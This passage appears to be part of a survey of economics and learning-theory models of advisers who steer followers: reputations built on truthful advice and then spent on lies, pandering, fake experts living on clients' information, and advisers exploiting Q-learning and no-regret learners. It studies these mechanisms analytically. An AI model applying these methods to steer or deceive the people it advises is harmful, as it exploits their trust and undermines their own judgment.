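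Small steps also have an advantage in legislation, according to the model in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017). People choose how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as evading taxes, and a law sets an upper limit. Each person then meets a random partner, who can report her for breaking the law only if he has obeyed it himself. If a new law forbids what most people already do, most of them break it, few can report anyone, and so still more people break it. A government that lowers the limit gradually can keep most people within the law at each stage, and their behaviour becomes the norm to which the next generation adjusts.

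Unlike the mechanism in the worked example, this one relies on fines and informers, but in both a series of smaller demands succeeds where a single large one fails. Acemoglu and Jackson mostly have useful laws in mind, such as those against unsafe products. Gradual steps could work equally well for a lawmaker with worse aims. Experiments are needed to show whether people respond to an adviser's rising demands in this way.

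### Followers who look at results

A single follower who looks only at her own payoff is in the same position as the friend who sees through John. Once the others accept the target, she obeys because she gets 4 by obeying and 0 by refusing.

Steering is harder if everyone judges the adviser by results and expects the others to do the same. Suppose that after each round c moves a quarter of the way towards one-tenth of what each follower got, instead of towards the share who obeyed. Free advice still gives each follower 10, so it raises c as before. But the target gives each only 4, so c falls from 0.6625 to 0.597 the first time the followers accept it. They refuse it the next time because each expects the others to have been put off too.

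Even this doesn't stop the adviser completely. If it returns to free advice whenever c is below 0.6, it can still get its target in about five rounds out of eight. It could also settle for an action that costs 5. Once c was at least 0.5, it could get that action in every round, because a payoff of 5 never pulls c below 0.5. When followers share this way of judging, the highest cost an adviser can impose on them round after round therefore falls from 10 to 5.

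### Followers who know what the adviser wants

The adviser in the example also benefits because its followers use one value of c for all its advice, whoever gains from it. If they kept a separate estimate for advice that served the adviser, three rounds of free advice would leave that estimate at 0.2, and they would refuse the target. This would require each follower to know which advice served the adviser and to expect the others to know it too. The adviser could still try raising the cost of its advice in steps, unless the followers recognised the early steps as part of its plan.

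Followers may be steered even if they know in general that advisers are biased. *Influential Opinion Leaders* (Loeper, Steiner and Stewart, 2012) studies a large population that has to settle on one of two options, A or B, such as two rival technologies. A wins if the share of followers who choose it exceeds a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Everyone gets a private hint about this threshold. A group of experts chooses first, and each follower sees what a few of them chose. Experts and followers all want to choose the winning option, but they also have their own tastes. A follower chooses A if she thinks its chance of winning is high enough for her taste, much as followers in the worked example obey once c reaches d/10.

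Suppose that one follower in ten always chooses A, one in ten always chooses B, and the rest choose A only if they think it more than 70% likely to win. Without experts, A wins with probability

0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.34.

The next version of the example adds experts who are much better informed than the followers. One in ten experts always chooses A and one in ten always chooses B. The rest lean slightly towards A, choosing it if they think it is at least 40% likely to win. By the formula of Loeper and colleagues, A wins 48% of the time if each follower sees one expert, rising to 90% as each follower sees more experts. At that point the experts' tastes decide every case that the followers with fixed choices don't settle.

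The followers are rational and know how the experts' tastes are distributed, but they don't correct for the bias because they can't tell when it matters. An expert who is sure that B will win chooses B, even if she prefers A. Her taste affects her choice only when she can't tell which will win. Since well-informed experts are seldom in doubt, followers reasonably treat the experts' choices as a forecast. In close cases this forecast leans towards A, and enough followers act on it to make A win. Cases that were slightly less close then become doubtful too, and the experts' tastes decide those as well.

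This no longer works if the followers know each expert's bias exactly. When they see experts with no fixed choice disagree, they can tell that the result is close, and they correct for the bias. Knowing each expert's bias only roughly does not protect them if the experts are much better informed. Followers may therefore need to know an adviser's aims precisely to correct for them.

Experts who always choose the same option have no influence by themselves, because their choices carry no information. Loeper and colleagues conclude that a company may benefit from offering opinion leaders a discount, but that paying them outright to adopt its product can backfire. They also cite the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989, where the first marches were small but the participants were not extremists, and huge crowds soon joined them. Some later protests were led by organised groups with more extreme views,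 and these protests failed.

The adviser in the worked example also wants the same outcome whatever the facts, but like the diner owner, it only has to make a recommendation that everyone expects the others to follow. No single expert in Loeper and colleagues' model has that role, and none has a record of being followed. The two examples therefore describe separate routes to influence, and a real adviser could use both. There is little field evidence on how often either works. Boudreau et al. (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, note that evidence from outside the laboratory on how leaders build agreement and mobilise people is still scarce.

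### A rival adviser or a vote

A lone follower can't escape the target because the others stay behind. A second adviser can help by giving them somewhere to go together.

Suppose that a rival recommends a free action at the same time as the first adviser recommends the target. Suppose also that followers expect a share c to obey the first adviser and everyone else to obey the rival. They then expect 10c − 6 from the target and 10(1 − c) from the rival's action, so they choose the rival if

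10(1 − c) > 10c − 6, that is, if c is below 0.8.

After three free rounds and one round of the target, c is 0.747, and the rival can still win. After a second round of the target, c is 0.81, and the rival can no longer win. This calculation favors the rival, since people who doubt the first adviser might follow neither adviser. If the rival also had a target, one that lowered each follower's payoff by 5, followers would gain only 1 each by switching.

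Followers could avoid this race against time by comparing what the advisers promise instead of how many people have obeyed them. *Norms and the evolution of leaders' followership* (Cabrales and Hauk, 2024) describes an early version of a model in which followers hear recommendations from two leaders, choose the one that promises them more, and punish that leader if the result falls short. In the worked example, a rival who promised 10 would beat an adviser who could promise only 4, whatever their compliance records. But followers must be able to punish hard enough to deter empty promises, or the adviser offering 4 could promise 11 instead.

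The current version of *Cooperating Through Leaders* (Levine, Modica and Rustichini, 2026) considers two groups that would both gain by cooperating but are each tempted not to. Each group has a leader who shares its preferences, and a third, common leader cares about the welfare of both groups. If the common leader speaks last and the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, the groups cooperate. If the common leader doesn't speak last, they still cooperate with high probability, provided the two group leaders face large penalties. Whether competition between leaders helps therefore depends on who speaks when and how large the penalty is for breaking a promise.

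A rival can also make things worse by persuading people to play safe. In the model that Cabrales and Hauk themselves propose, people stand in a circle and deal only with their nearest neighbours. The leaders never change their minds or try to please anyone. Some of the others get a bonus for doing the same as the nearest leader, and the size of this bonus measures the leader's charisma, which is innate and doesn't depend on past obedience. Take the payoffs of the target in the worked example, and consider a follower at the edge of a group that obeys. Half of her neighbours obey and half refuse, so obeying gives her

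½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1,

compared with 0 for refusing. She obeys only if the bonus is at least 1.

A leader who favours refusing can make obedience die out without having any charisma. If each person has 20 neighbours and the bonus for following the other leaders is below 0.5, one such leader is enough to end obedience everywhere except among the leaders who favour the target. If the bonus is between 0.5 and 1, obedience can survive only between two neighbouring leaders who both favour the target, and only if enough people there happened to obey at the start. When people stop following the adviser because of such a rival, they go from receiving 4 each to receiving 0.

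Competition for followers may also do harm when a question has a right answer. *Social learning among opinion leaders* (Song, 2025) models leaders who want both to be right and to have a large following, and finds that the wish for followers makes herding worse in the long run.

A vote can do what a rival does without requiring anyone to trust a second adviser. If the followers vote between the target and a free action, all of them prefer 10 to 4, and each learns from the result what the others want. The vote helps only if they expect one another to respect it. Discussion may help in a milder way, by changing how the leader behaves. *The power of leadership in changing social norms in heterogeneous societies* (Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval, 2026) reports an experiment in which leaders gave more weight to what the majority wanted when group members could talk among themselves.

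If the adviser decides what people can vote on, it can also steer them by offering a choice between the target and no common plan. They will vote for the target, because it gives them 4 and having no common plan gives them 0.

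## Theory: what obedience reveals when there is a right answer

When there is a right answer, past obedience is evidence of good advice only if followers can partly judge the advice for themselves. Even then, it may soon stop giving a newcomer any information.

### Four patients and a doctor

The numbers in this example are invented. A new doctor is equally likely to be good or useless. A good doctor's advice is right 80% of the time, and a useless doctor's 50%. Patients come to her one by one, each with a different complaint and a choice of two treatments, one of which is right. Each patient also has a hint of his own, perhaps from an earlier illness, which is right 70% of the time. He can see whether earlier patients obeyed the doctor, but not what their hints were or whether they recovered.

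The first patient expects the doctor to be right with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65. Since his hint is more reliable than that, he obeys only if the two agree. The probability that they agree is

- 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 if the doctor is good,
- 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 if she is useless.

By Bayes' rule, his obedience multiplies the odds that she is good by 0.62/0.50 = 1.24, while a refusal would multiply them by 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Obedience is evidence that she is good here because patients obey good advice more often than bad.

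Let q be the probability that the doctor is good. Her advice is then right with probability 0.5 + 0.3q, which is more than 0.7 when q is above 2/3. In that case, a patient does best to obey her even if his own hint contradicts her advice.

| Patients who have obeyed in a row | Odds that the doctor is good | Probability | Next patient, if his hint disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Refuses |
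| 1 | 1.24 | 0.55 | Refuses |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.61 | Refuses |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.66 | Refuses |
| 4 | 2.36 | 0.70 | Obeys |
| 5 or more | 2.36 | 0.70 | Obeys |

The fifth patient obeys whatever his hint is, and so does everyone after him. They would obey a good doctor or a useless one, so the probability that the doctor is good stays at about 0.70 even if a thousand more patients obey. Someone who used the compliance rule and counted every act of obedience equally would be almost 99% sure that the doctor was good after twenty patients had obeyed.

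The fifth patient has good reason to follow the doctor, because her advice is now right about 71% of the time on average, slightly more often than his hint. But if her advice is in fact useless, every later patient chooses correctly only half the time, when he could have been right 70% of the time by following his hint instead.

This happens to a large share of useless doctors. A good doctor eventually reaches the point where everyone obeys, even after a few early refusals. The odds that a doctor at that point is good are between 2 and 2.48, because one act of obedience has just raised them above 2. If there were equal numbers of good and useless doctors to begin with, between 40 and 50 useless ones therefore reach this point for every 100 good ones.

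An accuracy record is much more informative. Suppose that patients could see that a doctor had been right eight times out of ten. The odds that she is good would be

(0.8/0.5)⁸ × (0.2/0.5)² ≈ 6.9,

which is a probability of 0.87. Another ten results like these would raise it to 0.98, while a doctor who was right five times out of ten would fall to 0.10. If the doctor is good, one known result adds as much evidence on average as six or seven patients' obedience, and results remain informative after everyone has started to obey.

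One visible failure would also end the automatic obedience, at least for a while. It would cut the odds from 2.36 to 0.95, and patients would go back to using their hints. A patient whose own hint was right 75% of the time would have a similar effect, because he would still refuse advice he thought wrong. Others could then learn from his choice, provided they knew how well informed he was.

### An adviser who guesses what people already want

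A useless doctor who advises honestly has a one-in-sixteen chance that her first four patients all obey. If she can tell which treatment each patient favours and recommends it, all four will obey. Even if she guesses correctly only 90% of the time, all four will obey about 66% of the time.

She can then recommend whatever treatment she wants to sell. The fifth patient obeys even if his hint points the other way, because he takes the first four patients' obedience as a sign of her skill. An outsider who knew that useless doctors played this trick on unsuspecting patients would take the same obedience as evidence against her. A good doctor is obeyed four times in a row with probability 0.62⁴, or about 0.15, and a doctor who plays the trick is always obeyed four times in a row. The outsider would lower the probability that she is good from 0.50 to 0.13.

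A record of her accuracy in the first months would only partly protect patients. Their hints are right 70% of the time, so her early advice is too. A patient who saw seven successes in ten would put the probability that she is good at 0.63, even though she had told her patients nothing they didn't already know. He would discover the trick only from the results of her later advice.

### Winning trust with the truth and spending it on a lie

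An adviser can still deceive followers who judge her by accuracy, but she first has to be useful to them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives he doesn't know. That person becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, or by doing useful services, and may eventually benefit from exploiting the trust this earns.

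Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whom the listener expects to lie half the time. Each statement that turns out true then doubles the odds that the adviser is a friend. After three such statements the odds are 8 to 1, so the listener is 89% sure that she is a friend. He is about 94% sure that her next statement will be true, because he expects even an enemy to tell the truth half the time. An enemy can exploit that trust by lying. If he can check every statement afterwards, her first lie exposes her completely, so she does best to save it for a decision that matters a great deal to her. She faces the same kind of choice as the court that was tempted to announce a speed limit in the bad state, and she tells the truth for as long as her future influence is worth more to her than the lie.

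Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose information is imperfect. They study people with inside information who can move the price of an asset by making misleading announcements about it. Even an honest insider is sometimes mistaken, so the public can't be sure that a false announcement was a lie. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

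The numbers from the doctor example show how often a dishonest forecaster can lie without losing his reputation. Suppose an honest forecaster is right 80% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information, but the public expects him to say the opposite of what he believes half the time, which would make him right 50% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds that a forecaster is honest by 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4. Two successes slightly more than make up for one failure, since 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.024. A dishonest forecaster who actually lied about 23% of the time would be right about 66% of the time, which is just enough to keep his reputation steady in the long run.

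That calculation depends on the public overestimating how often he lies. If people knew the true rate, they would slowly realize he was dishonest, and the odds they gave to his being honest would typically halve about every 13 forecasts. In the working paper of the same title, Benabou and Laroque suggest that restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify.

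In both models, listeners get some useful information in return for their trust. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the bad adviser's truthful periods as an investment in reputation and her lies as a way of exploiting it. The doctor who flattered her patients made no such investment, because an adviser can build a record of compliance without giving anyone useful information.

### When honest advisers distort their advice

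Morris's own result is that an adviser with no hidden aims may also lie. In one of his examples, a financial adviser knows something about how a risky asset will perform. A good adviser wants what is best for the investor, while a bad one wants him to buy as much as possible, perhaps because she has surplus stock to get rid of. The investor doesn't know which kind she is, but he sees how the asset performed before he consults her once more.

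Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and her information is right 80% of the time. If the investor expects a good adviser to be honest and a bad one to always say "buy", the adviser's reputation changes as follows.

| What she says | How the asset performs | Probability that she is good |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't buy" | Well or badly | 1.00 |
| "Buy" | Well | 0.44 |
| "Buy" | Badly | 0.17 |

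The probability started at 0.50, so "buy" damages her reputation even when it proves right. A good adviser who believes the asset will do well therefore has a reason to say "don't buy". This would hurt the investor today, but he would take her advice more seriously next time, when she means to be honest.

In hindsight, the investor should have invested 1 if the asset does well and 0 if it does badly, and Morris measures his loss by the square of the gap between that amount and what he invests. With these numbers, the lie raises his expected loss in this decision by 0.32 and lowers it in the next by about 0.026. So the good adviser will lie if the next decision matters more than about 12 times as much as this one.

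The investor can work this out too, and he will stop treating "don't buy" as proof of honesty. Morris shows that if the good adviser cares enough about her reputation, no information gets through, even though she wants that reputation only for the investor's sake, so that he will listen to her later. Reputation also does some good in the model, because it makes bad advisers more careful and easier to identify. Whether the investor gains or loses overall depends on the model's parameters.

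Professional advisers may also want to look well informed. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who cares only about looking well informed, not about what anyone does with her advice. She receives a private signal, which may be strong or weak, and then makes a statement. An evaluator later sees the truth and judges how able she is. Able experts are right more often, so she has a reason to improve her chance of being right by leaning towards what everyone already believes instead of reporting her signal honestly.

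In a simplified version, a forecaster must predict a boom or a slump. Her signal is right 80% of the time if she is able and 50% if she is not. She thinks the two are equally likely, so she expects her signal to be right 65% of the time. Suppose everyone thinks a boom 75% likely and her signal points to a slump. By Bayes' rule, she should still think a boom 62% likely. If the evaluator takes her forecast at face value, he will raise the probability that she is able to 0.62 if she is right and lower it to 0.29 if she is wrong. She expects that probability to average 0.49 if she predicts a boom and 0.41 if she predicts a slump. She therefore predicts a boom whatever her signal, and nobody learns anything from her forecast. With these numbers, she is honest only if neither outcome looks more than 65% likely beforehand.

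In the full model, where signals vary in strength, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the expert can never send more than two distinct messages. At best, she can convey which way her information points, but not how strongly.

They also consider experts who speak one after another about the same question. Each learns from the earlier ones, until the shared belief is so strong that nobody has a reason to contradict it. In the simplified version, suppose a boom and a slump at first seem equally likely, and the first two forecasters honestly predict a boom. Everyone should then think a boom about 78% likely, and every later forecaster will predict one, even in the roughly 22% of cases where the first two are wrong. Listeners stop learning too soon, as the doctor's patients did, even though here everyone eventually finds out who was right.

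### Recommending what people will accept

An adviser may shape her advice around what people will accept even if she doesn't care about her reputation. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser has only one decision to influence. One example is a chief executive who recommends investment projects to a company's board. She knows what each project is worth, and both she and the board want the better one. But she gets nothing if the board rejects them all, while the board can put the money to some other use.

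In their numerical example, project 1 is worth either 1 or 7 and project 2 is worth either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely and the two projects independent. If the executive always recommended the better project, he would recommend project 1 only when it was worth 7, and project 2 whenever project 1 was worth 1. Project 2 would therefore be worth 5 on average when he recommended it. If the alternative use of the money is worth 5.2, the board would then accept project 1 and reject project 2, even though project 2 has the higher average value before he speaks.

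The executive would then have a reason to recommend project 1 even when it was the worse of the two, because he prefers a project worth 1 to no project. Che and colleagues find an equilibrium in which he sometimes does this. When the alternative is worth 5.2, their formulas give the following results:

| Value of project 1 | Value of project 2 | What the executive recommends | What the board does |
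|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 or 6 | Project 1 | Accepts |
| 1 | 6 | Project 2 | Accepts one time in four |
| 1 | 4 | Project 1 one time in three, otherwise project 2 | Always accepts project 1, accepts project 2 one time in four |

The executive's occasional bias towards project 1 makes his recommendation of project 2 more convincing. He recommends project 2 less often when it is worth only 4, so its average value when he does recommend it is 5.2. That is enough for the board to accept it some of the time. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, he is indifferent between recommending project 1, which gives him 1 for certain, and recommending project 2, which gives him a one-in-four chance of 4.

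In this example, the board always obeys the adviser's worst recommendation, a project worth 1, but refuses three times out of four when he recommends a project worth 6. An observer who judged these two recommendations only by how often the board obeyed them would rank the worse one higher.

The board understands all this and still can't avoid the loss. It gets 5.75 on average, but would get 6 if it let the executive decide. Che and colleagues show more generally that whenever advice involves such pandering, the decision-maker does better by handing over the decision. That result depends on the two sides agreeing about which project is better, so delegating would not protect a board from an executive who has his own target outcome.

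If the alternative is worth more than 5.5, the board rejects everything, and the executive's knowledge goes to waste.

### Results that people see only if someone obeyed

An accuracy record can also mislead if it leaves out the advice that people refused. When a patient declines an operation, no one learns how it would have gone, so the known results all come from patients who obeyed.

Suppose the patients in the doctor example obey only when their own hints agree with her advice, and others can see how the treatment went only if the patient took it. A useless doctor's advice is right half the time overall, but 70% of the time when the patient's hint agrees with it, because the hint itself is right 70% of the time. A good doctor's advice is right about 90% of the time when the hint agrees.

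Someone who compared the visible results with the doctors' overall success rates of 80% and 50% would be over 99% sure that a useless doctor was good after seeing 70 successes in 100 treatments. Correcting for how patients decided whether to obey reverses the conclusion, even with much less evidence. After 7 successes in 10, the correction lowers the probability that she is good from 0.63 to 0.17. To make it, a newcomer has to know how the patients decided, which a list of successes and failures does not show.

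An adviser can also choose how often to risk a visible failure. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Her client always follows a safe recommendation, but follows a risky one with a probability that rises with her reputation. If he takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it succeeds. Her reputation does not change if she recommends the safe option or he rejects the risky one.

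Let S be what the expert gains in reputation from a visible success, F what she loses from a visible failure, and b any bonus she receives for success. She recommends the risky option only if she thinks its chance of success is at least

F/(S + b + F).

This formula doesn't include the chance that the client will take the risk. If he vetoes it, the adviser is as well off as if she had recommended the safe option, so she considers only the case where he goes ahead.

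Suppose again that a good expert's risky advice succeeds 80% of the time and a useless one's 50%, and that the expert values her reputation in proportion to the probability that she is good. If that probability is 0.2 and there is no bonus, she recommends the risky option when she thinks it is at least 56% likely to succeed. If the probability is 0.9, her threshold rises to 77%, because observers already expect more of her. A success adds only 0.035 to her reputation, while a failure takes away 0.117. A little-known surgeon would therefore recommend an operation with a 70% chance of success, but a famous one would not.

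Lukyanov and Vlasova find that the threshold rises with reputation whenever the damage from failure grows enough relative to the reward for success. They predict, but do not test, that senior experts will recommend risks less often than junior ones and succeed more often when they do. A bonus for success can offset this caution. In the example, a bonus worth about 6% of a perfect reputation would bring the famous surgeon's threshold back down to 56%. A stricter committee wouldn't change what experts recommend, but it would slow learning about them because fewer risky recommendations would go ahead.

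The model assumes that observers learn nothing from a recommendation to play safe. In practice, they might come to suspect an expert who never recommends anything else. If they don't, she can keep a high reputation and a perfect compliance record while never again giving advice that could be proved wrong.

*Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) presents a separate model in which the expert's reputation affects how well people carry out her advice. Success requires both a suitable treatment and effort by the person following it, and people make more effort when they trust the expert. As evidence, the paper cites research in which patients who trusted their doctor were more likely to keep to a treatment.

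For example, suppose that a good doctor's risky treatment suits the patient 80% of the time and a less able doctor's 50% of the time. A suitable treatment works with a probability equal to the patient's effort. The table shows how one result changes the estimated probability that a doctor is good, starting from 50%.

| Patient's effort | Probability that she is good after a success | After a failure |
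|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Even good treatments often fail when patients make little effort, so a failure is stronger evidence against the doctor when her patients try hard. A success is equally good evidence in both cases. A trusted expert, whose patients try hard, therefore has more to lose from failure, and she again becomes more cautious as her reputation rises. In this model, her reputation can also stop changing because she no longer recommends anything that would reveal more about her ability.

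When followers obey wholeheartedly, a failure is more informative, but the adviser may also be less willing to risk one. An adviser who wants one particular outcome may not be as cautious.

### Experts who live on their clients' knowledge

Exposing an expert who knows nothing is hard, even with a long public record of results. Silva (2020) explains why in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, starting with earlier research on how to test forecasters. Suppose an expert claims to know the probability of rain tomorrow. She passes a test if it rains after she gives a probability of at least one-half, or stays dry after she gives a lower one. A fake who picks a number at random passes half the time. A real expert does no better if the true probability is exactly one-half, so a tester who considers only the worst case can't tell the two apart.

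The test becomes useful if the tester knows how the chance of rain varies. If every probability is equally likely, a real expert passes three-quarters of the time. A tester who began by thinking fakes and real experts equally likely should then think that someone who fails is a fake with probability 2/3 (Silva gives 3/4, but Bayes' rule gives 2/3). Over many tests, the tester should be able to identify the fakes.

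Silva's main result is that a fake expert can keep her reputation forever if her clients unknowingly supply the knowledge she claims to have. In his model, clients visit an expert one at a time, at a cost, and each must choose between two actions, left and right. Each client tells the expert his private information, and everyone can see whether earlier clients chose correctly. The expert may have real insight into which action is correct, but a fake has almost nothing to go on except what her clients have told her.

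In Silva's example, each client's information is a number s between 0 and 1. If the previous client's number was at least one-half, the chance that left is the correct choice for the current client is s. If the previous client's number was lower, the chance is 1 − s. A client who knows only his own number can't tell which case he is in, so he can do no better than guess. The expert has spoken to the previous client, so she knows which case applies and can advise him. If his number is 0.9 and the previous client's was 0.3, she recommends right, which is correct 90% of the time. Averaged over all numbers, her advice is correct three times out of four.

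If a real expert would also be correct three times out of four, clients can't tell the two apart, however much data they have. Silva proves a more general result. Suppose a real expert would be at least as accurate as a well-connected fake, the fake's advice is worth more than the cost of a visit, and clients start out confident enough that the adviser is real. Then there is an equilibrium in which every client consults the adviser and nobody changes his estimate of the chance that she is a fake, whatever the results.

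Silva compares this with a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from new ones. The expert's reputation brings her clients, their information makes her advice good, and the good advice maintains her reputation. Unlike a Ponzi scheme, this can go on forever, and the clients gain from it. The oracle at Delphi, whose priests claimed to speak for the gods, inspired the theory. Some historians think the priests gave good advice because influential visitors from many places kept them well informed. Silva acknowledges that the theory is hard to confirm, because a successful fake looks just like a real expert.

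Clients in this model have little reason to mind the deception while it lasts, because the fake wants only to be consulted and so gives them the best advice she can. A fake who wanted a particular outcome could use the same reputation to mislead them, although the public results would then begin to count against her. Clients would also be wrong to follow her on a question if none of them had told her anything useful about it.

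She could admit that her knowledge comes from her visitors, but this might ruin the service for everyone. A client who knew the truth might decide that what others had told her was not worth the trip. She would then know less, so the next client would have less reason to visit too. Silva finds that under some plausible assumptions, people eventually stop consulting an expert they know is a fake, even though they would all have continued to consult her if she had kept pretending.

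## Simulations and learning algorithms: advisers facing followers that learn

The followers in the hand-worked steering example trusted the adviser according to how many people had obeyed it. A follower could instead learn from her own results. She tries both obeying and refusing, tracks what each has earned her, and comes to prefer whichever has earned more. She ignores whether other people obey, so she will stop following an adviser whom everyone else obeys if its advice costs her money.

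Researchers model such a follower as a learning algorithm, which updates its estimates by a fixed rule after each reward. An adviser that knows the updating rule can influence what she experiences, and so what she learns, even though she may seem harder to fool than someone who uses the compliance rule.

### Steering drivers who learn from their journeys

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, simulate between 100 and 900 drivers who repeatedly choose among three routes. Two of the routes, "up" and "down", each combine a wide road, which always takes 1 unit of time, with a narrow road, which takes as long as the share of drivers using it. The third route, "cross", uses both narrow roads. If u, d and c are the shares of drivers who choose each route, the travel times are

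- up: 1 + u + c,
- down: 1 + d + c,
- cross: (u + c) + (d + c).

Crossing is never slower than the other routes, because a narrow road takes at most 1. But if everyone crosses, everyone takes 2. If half the drivers went up and half went down, everyone would take 1.5, but a single driver who then crossed would take only about 1. The even split is therefore not an equilibrium, and no adviser could hold drivers to it if they always chose their best reply.

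These drivers use Q-learning instead. Each driver has a table with a row for every signal the adviser might send and a column for every route. The entries are her estimates of the reward, which is minus the travel time. She usually takes the route with the highest entry in the row for the signal she has received, and sometimes tries a route at random. She then updates that one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

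(Q-learning can also take account of later rewards, but the main simulations leave this out.)

Suppose a driver's estimates after a red signal are −1.5 for up, −1.6 for down and −1.4 for cross. She crosses on a day when everyone else does too, and the trip takes 2. Her estimate for crossing falls to −1.46, and after another such day to −1.51. The next time she sees red, she will go up. She doesn't know that going up would also have taken 2 on those two days.

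The adviser can see every driver's table, so it knows which route each signal will make her take. It uses this knowledge to split as many drivers as it can between up and down. It sends drivers who would cross whatever it said the signal that will most discourage them from crossing. It has to keep changing its signals, because a driver who always gets the same one uses only one row of her table and learns as if there were no adviser.

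Carissimo and colleagues scored the results from 0, when everyone crosses, to 1, when the drivers split evenly between up and down. They averaged 40 runs of 10,000 rounds for each setting. With 93 signals, the adviser brought the score very close to 1. With only three, the drivers did about as well as without an adviser, scoring between 0 and 1. Random signals gave the worst results, and with three random signals the score fell to 0. An adviser that wanted congestion, perhaps because it collected a toll on the crossing, could apparently cause it just by sending random signals.

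More signals help because each one adds a row to every driver's table, which makes it more likely that some signal will send her where the adviser wants. If each row has a 5% chance of favouring a given route, the chance that at least one row favours it is 14% with three rows and 99% with 93.

### Control without obedience

When there are as many signals as routes, each signal can name a route, so one can ask whether drivers obey. Carissimo and colleagues call a recommendation aligned if it names the route that the driver has learned to value most after hearing it, and they treat alignment as a measure of trust. They call a recommendation manipulative if the adviser gives it knowing that it is not aligned. For example, an adviser might say "down" to a driver because the adviser knows she will go up in response.

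A simpler network without the crossing shows that an adviser can control drivers who don't obey it. At first, 100 drivers value up and down equally, and they go up when there is a tie. One adviser starts by telling everyone to go up. They all do, the road is crowded, and they learn to go down when they hear "up". They have learned nothing about "down", so they would still go up if they heard it. From then on, the adviser says "up" to half of them and "down" to the other half. Everyone does the opposite of what it says, and the traffic splits evenly.

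Another adviser starts by telling everyone to go down. They all go up, and learn that going up is a bad response to "down". When this adviser then divides the drivers as the first did, they all obey, and the traffic again splits evenly. A newcomer who used the compliance rule would trust the second adviser and ignore the first, although both decide where every driver goes.

If manipulation means leading people to an outcome they would reject, neither adviser manipulates these drivers, since they would all choose the even split. By the same standard, an adviser with perfectly aligned recommendations could still manipulate drivers by leading them to a bad outcome, because alignment measures only whether followers do as the adviser says.

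In the network with the crossing, an adviser limited to three signals often had to choose between short journeys and obedient drivers. The adviser that ignored alignment usually achieved the shortest travel times, but its recommendations were poorly aligned. An adviser that gave aligned recommendations whenever possible kept the drivers' trust, but journeys were longer. However, when drivers began with misaligned estimates and chose at random more than 8% of the time, the aligned adviser produced the shortest journeys.

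### Which learning rules an adviser can exploit

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that recommendations alone can sometimes steer a "no-regret" learner if the adviser knows something the follower doesn't. Carissimo and colleagues suspected that they could not. Lin and Chen compare what the adviser gets with its *open-commitment value*, the most it could earn per round by announcing a policy in advance and keeping to it while the follower responded as well as possible.

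Here is their main example, with a story and round numbers added. Each day prices are equally likely to fall or rise. An adviser knows which will happen and shows its client a red or a blue card.

| | Client sells | Client buys | Client stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's payoff if prices fall | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Client's payoff if prices rise | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adviser's payoff if prices fall | 0 | 0 | −2 |
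| Adviser's payoff if prices rise | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The adviser wants the client to stay out when prices rise. But a client who knew the adviser's policy would stay out only when a fall was at least as likely as a rise, so the adviser's open-commitment value is 0.

Now suppose that for each colour, the client simply picks whatever would have earned most in total on past days when he saw that colour. For 2,000 days the adviser shows red before every fall and blue before every rise. The client learns to sell on red and buy on blue, and earns 1,100. For the next 2,000 days the adviser swaps the colours:

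- Red now comes before a rise. Selling has a total of only 100 to its credit, so the client gives it up after 100 losses. Buying on red would have lost 1,000 in the first period, and it takes until the end of the second to make that up. So he stays out for about 900 days, and the adviser earns 1,800.
- Blue now comes before a fall. Buying on blue has a total of 1,000 to its credit, so the client goes on buying and loses almost all of it.

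The adviser averages 0.45 a day, although open commitment would have earned it nothing. (Lin and Chen's table gives the adviser −2 when the client buys before a fall, but their calculation uses 0, as this one does. With −2, swapping the colours would not pay.)

A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always making the same choice whenever it saw a given signal. This client has no regret, because he ends with a total of 0 and no fixed choice for red or for blue would have earned more. His *swap regret* is how much more he would have earned by replacing one choice with another every time he made the first. This is 900, because on the 900 days when he saw red and stayed out, he could have bought instead.

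Lin and Chen prove general limits on what the adviser can get.

| How the follower learns | Adviser's average payoff compared with its open-commitment value |
|---|---|
| By any rule that makes average regret shrink to zero | Can be at least as high, minus an amount that shrinks with the square root of average regret |
| By a mean-based rule, which rarely makes a choice whose past total is well behind another's | Sometimes much higher, however many rounds there are |
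| By any rule that makes average swap regret shrink to zero | Never higher by more than an amount that shrinks in proportion to average swap regret |

The cap in the last row holds even if the adviser knows the follower's algorithm and keeps changing its policy. To see why, we can treat the adviser's signal and the algorithm's resulting choice as a single, more detailed signal. A follower with little swap regret could gain little by responding differently to any of these signals. He is therefore responding almost as well as possible to a policy that the adviser could have announced openly, and no such policy gives the adviser more than its open-commitment value.

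Several popular algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites earlier work in which a seller takes almost all the gains from trade with a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm. Followers who merely make small errors are much safer. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) finds that, under certain conditions, these errors barely change what an adviser can get.

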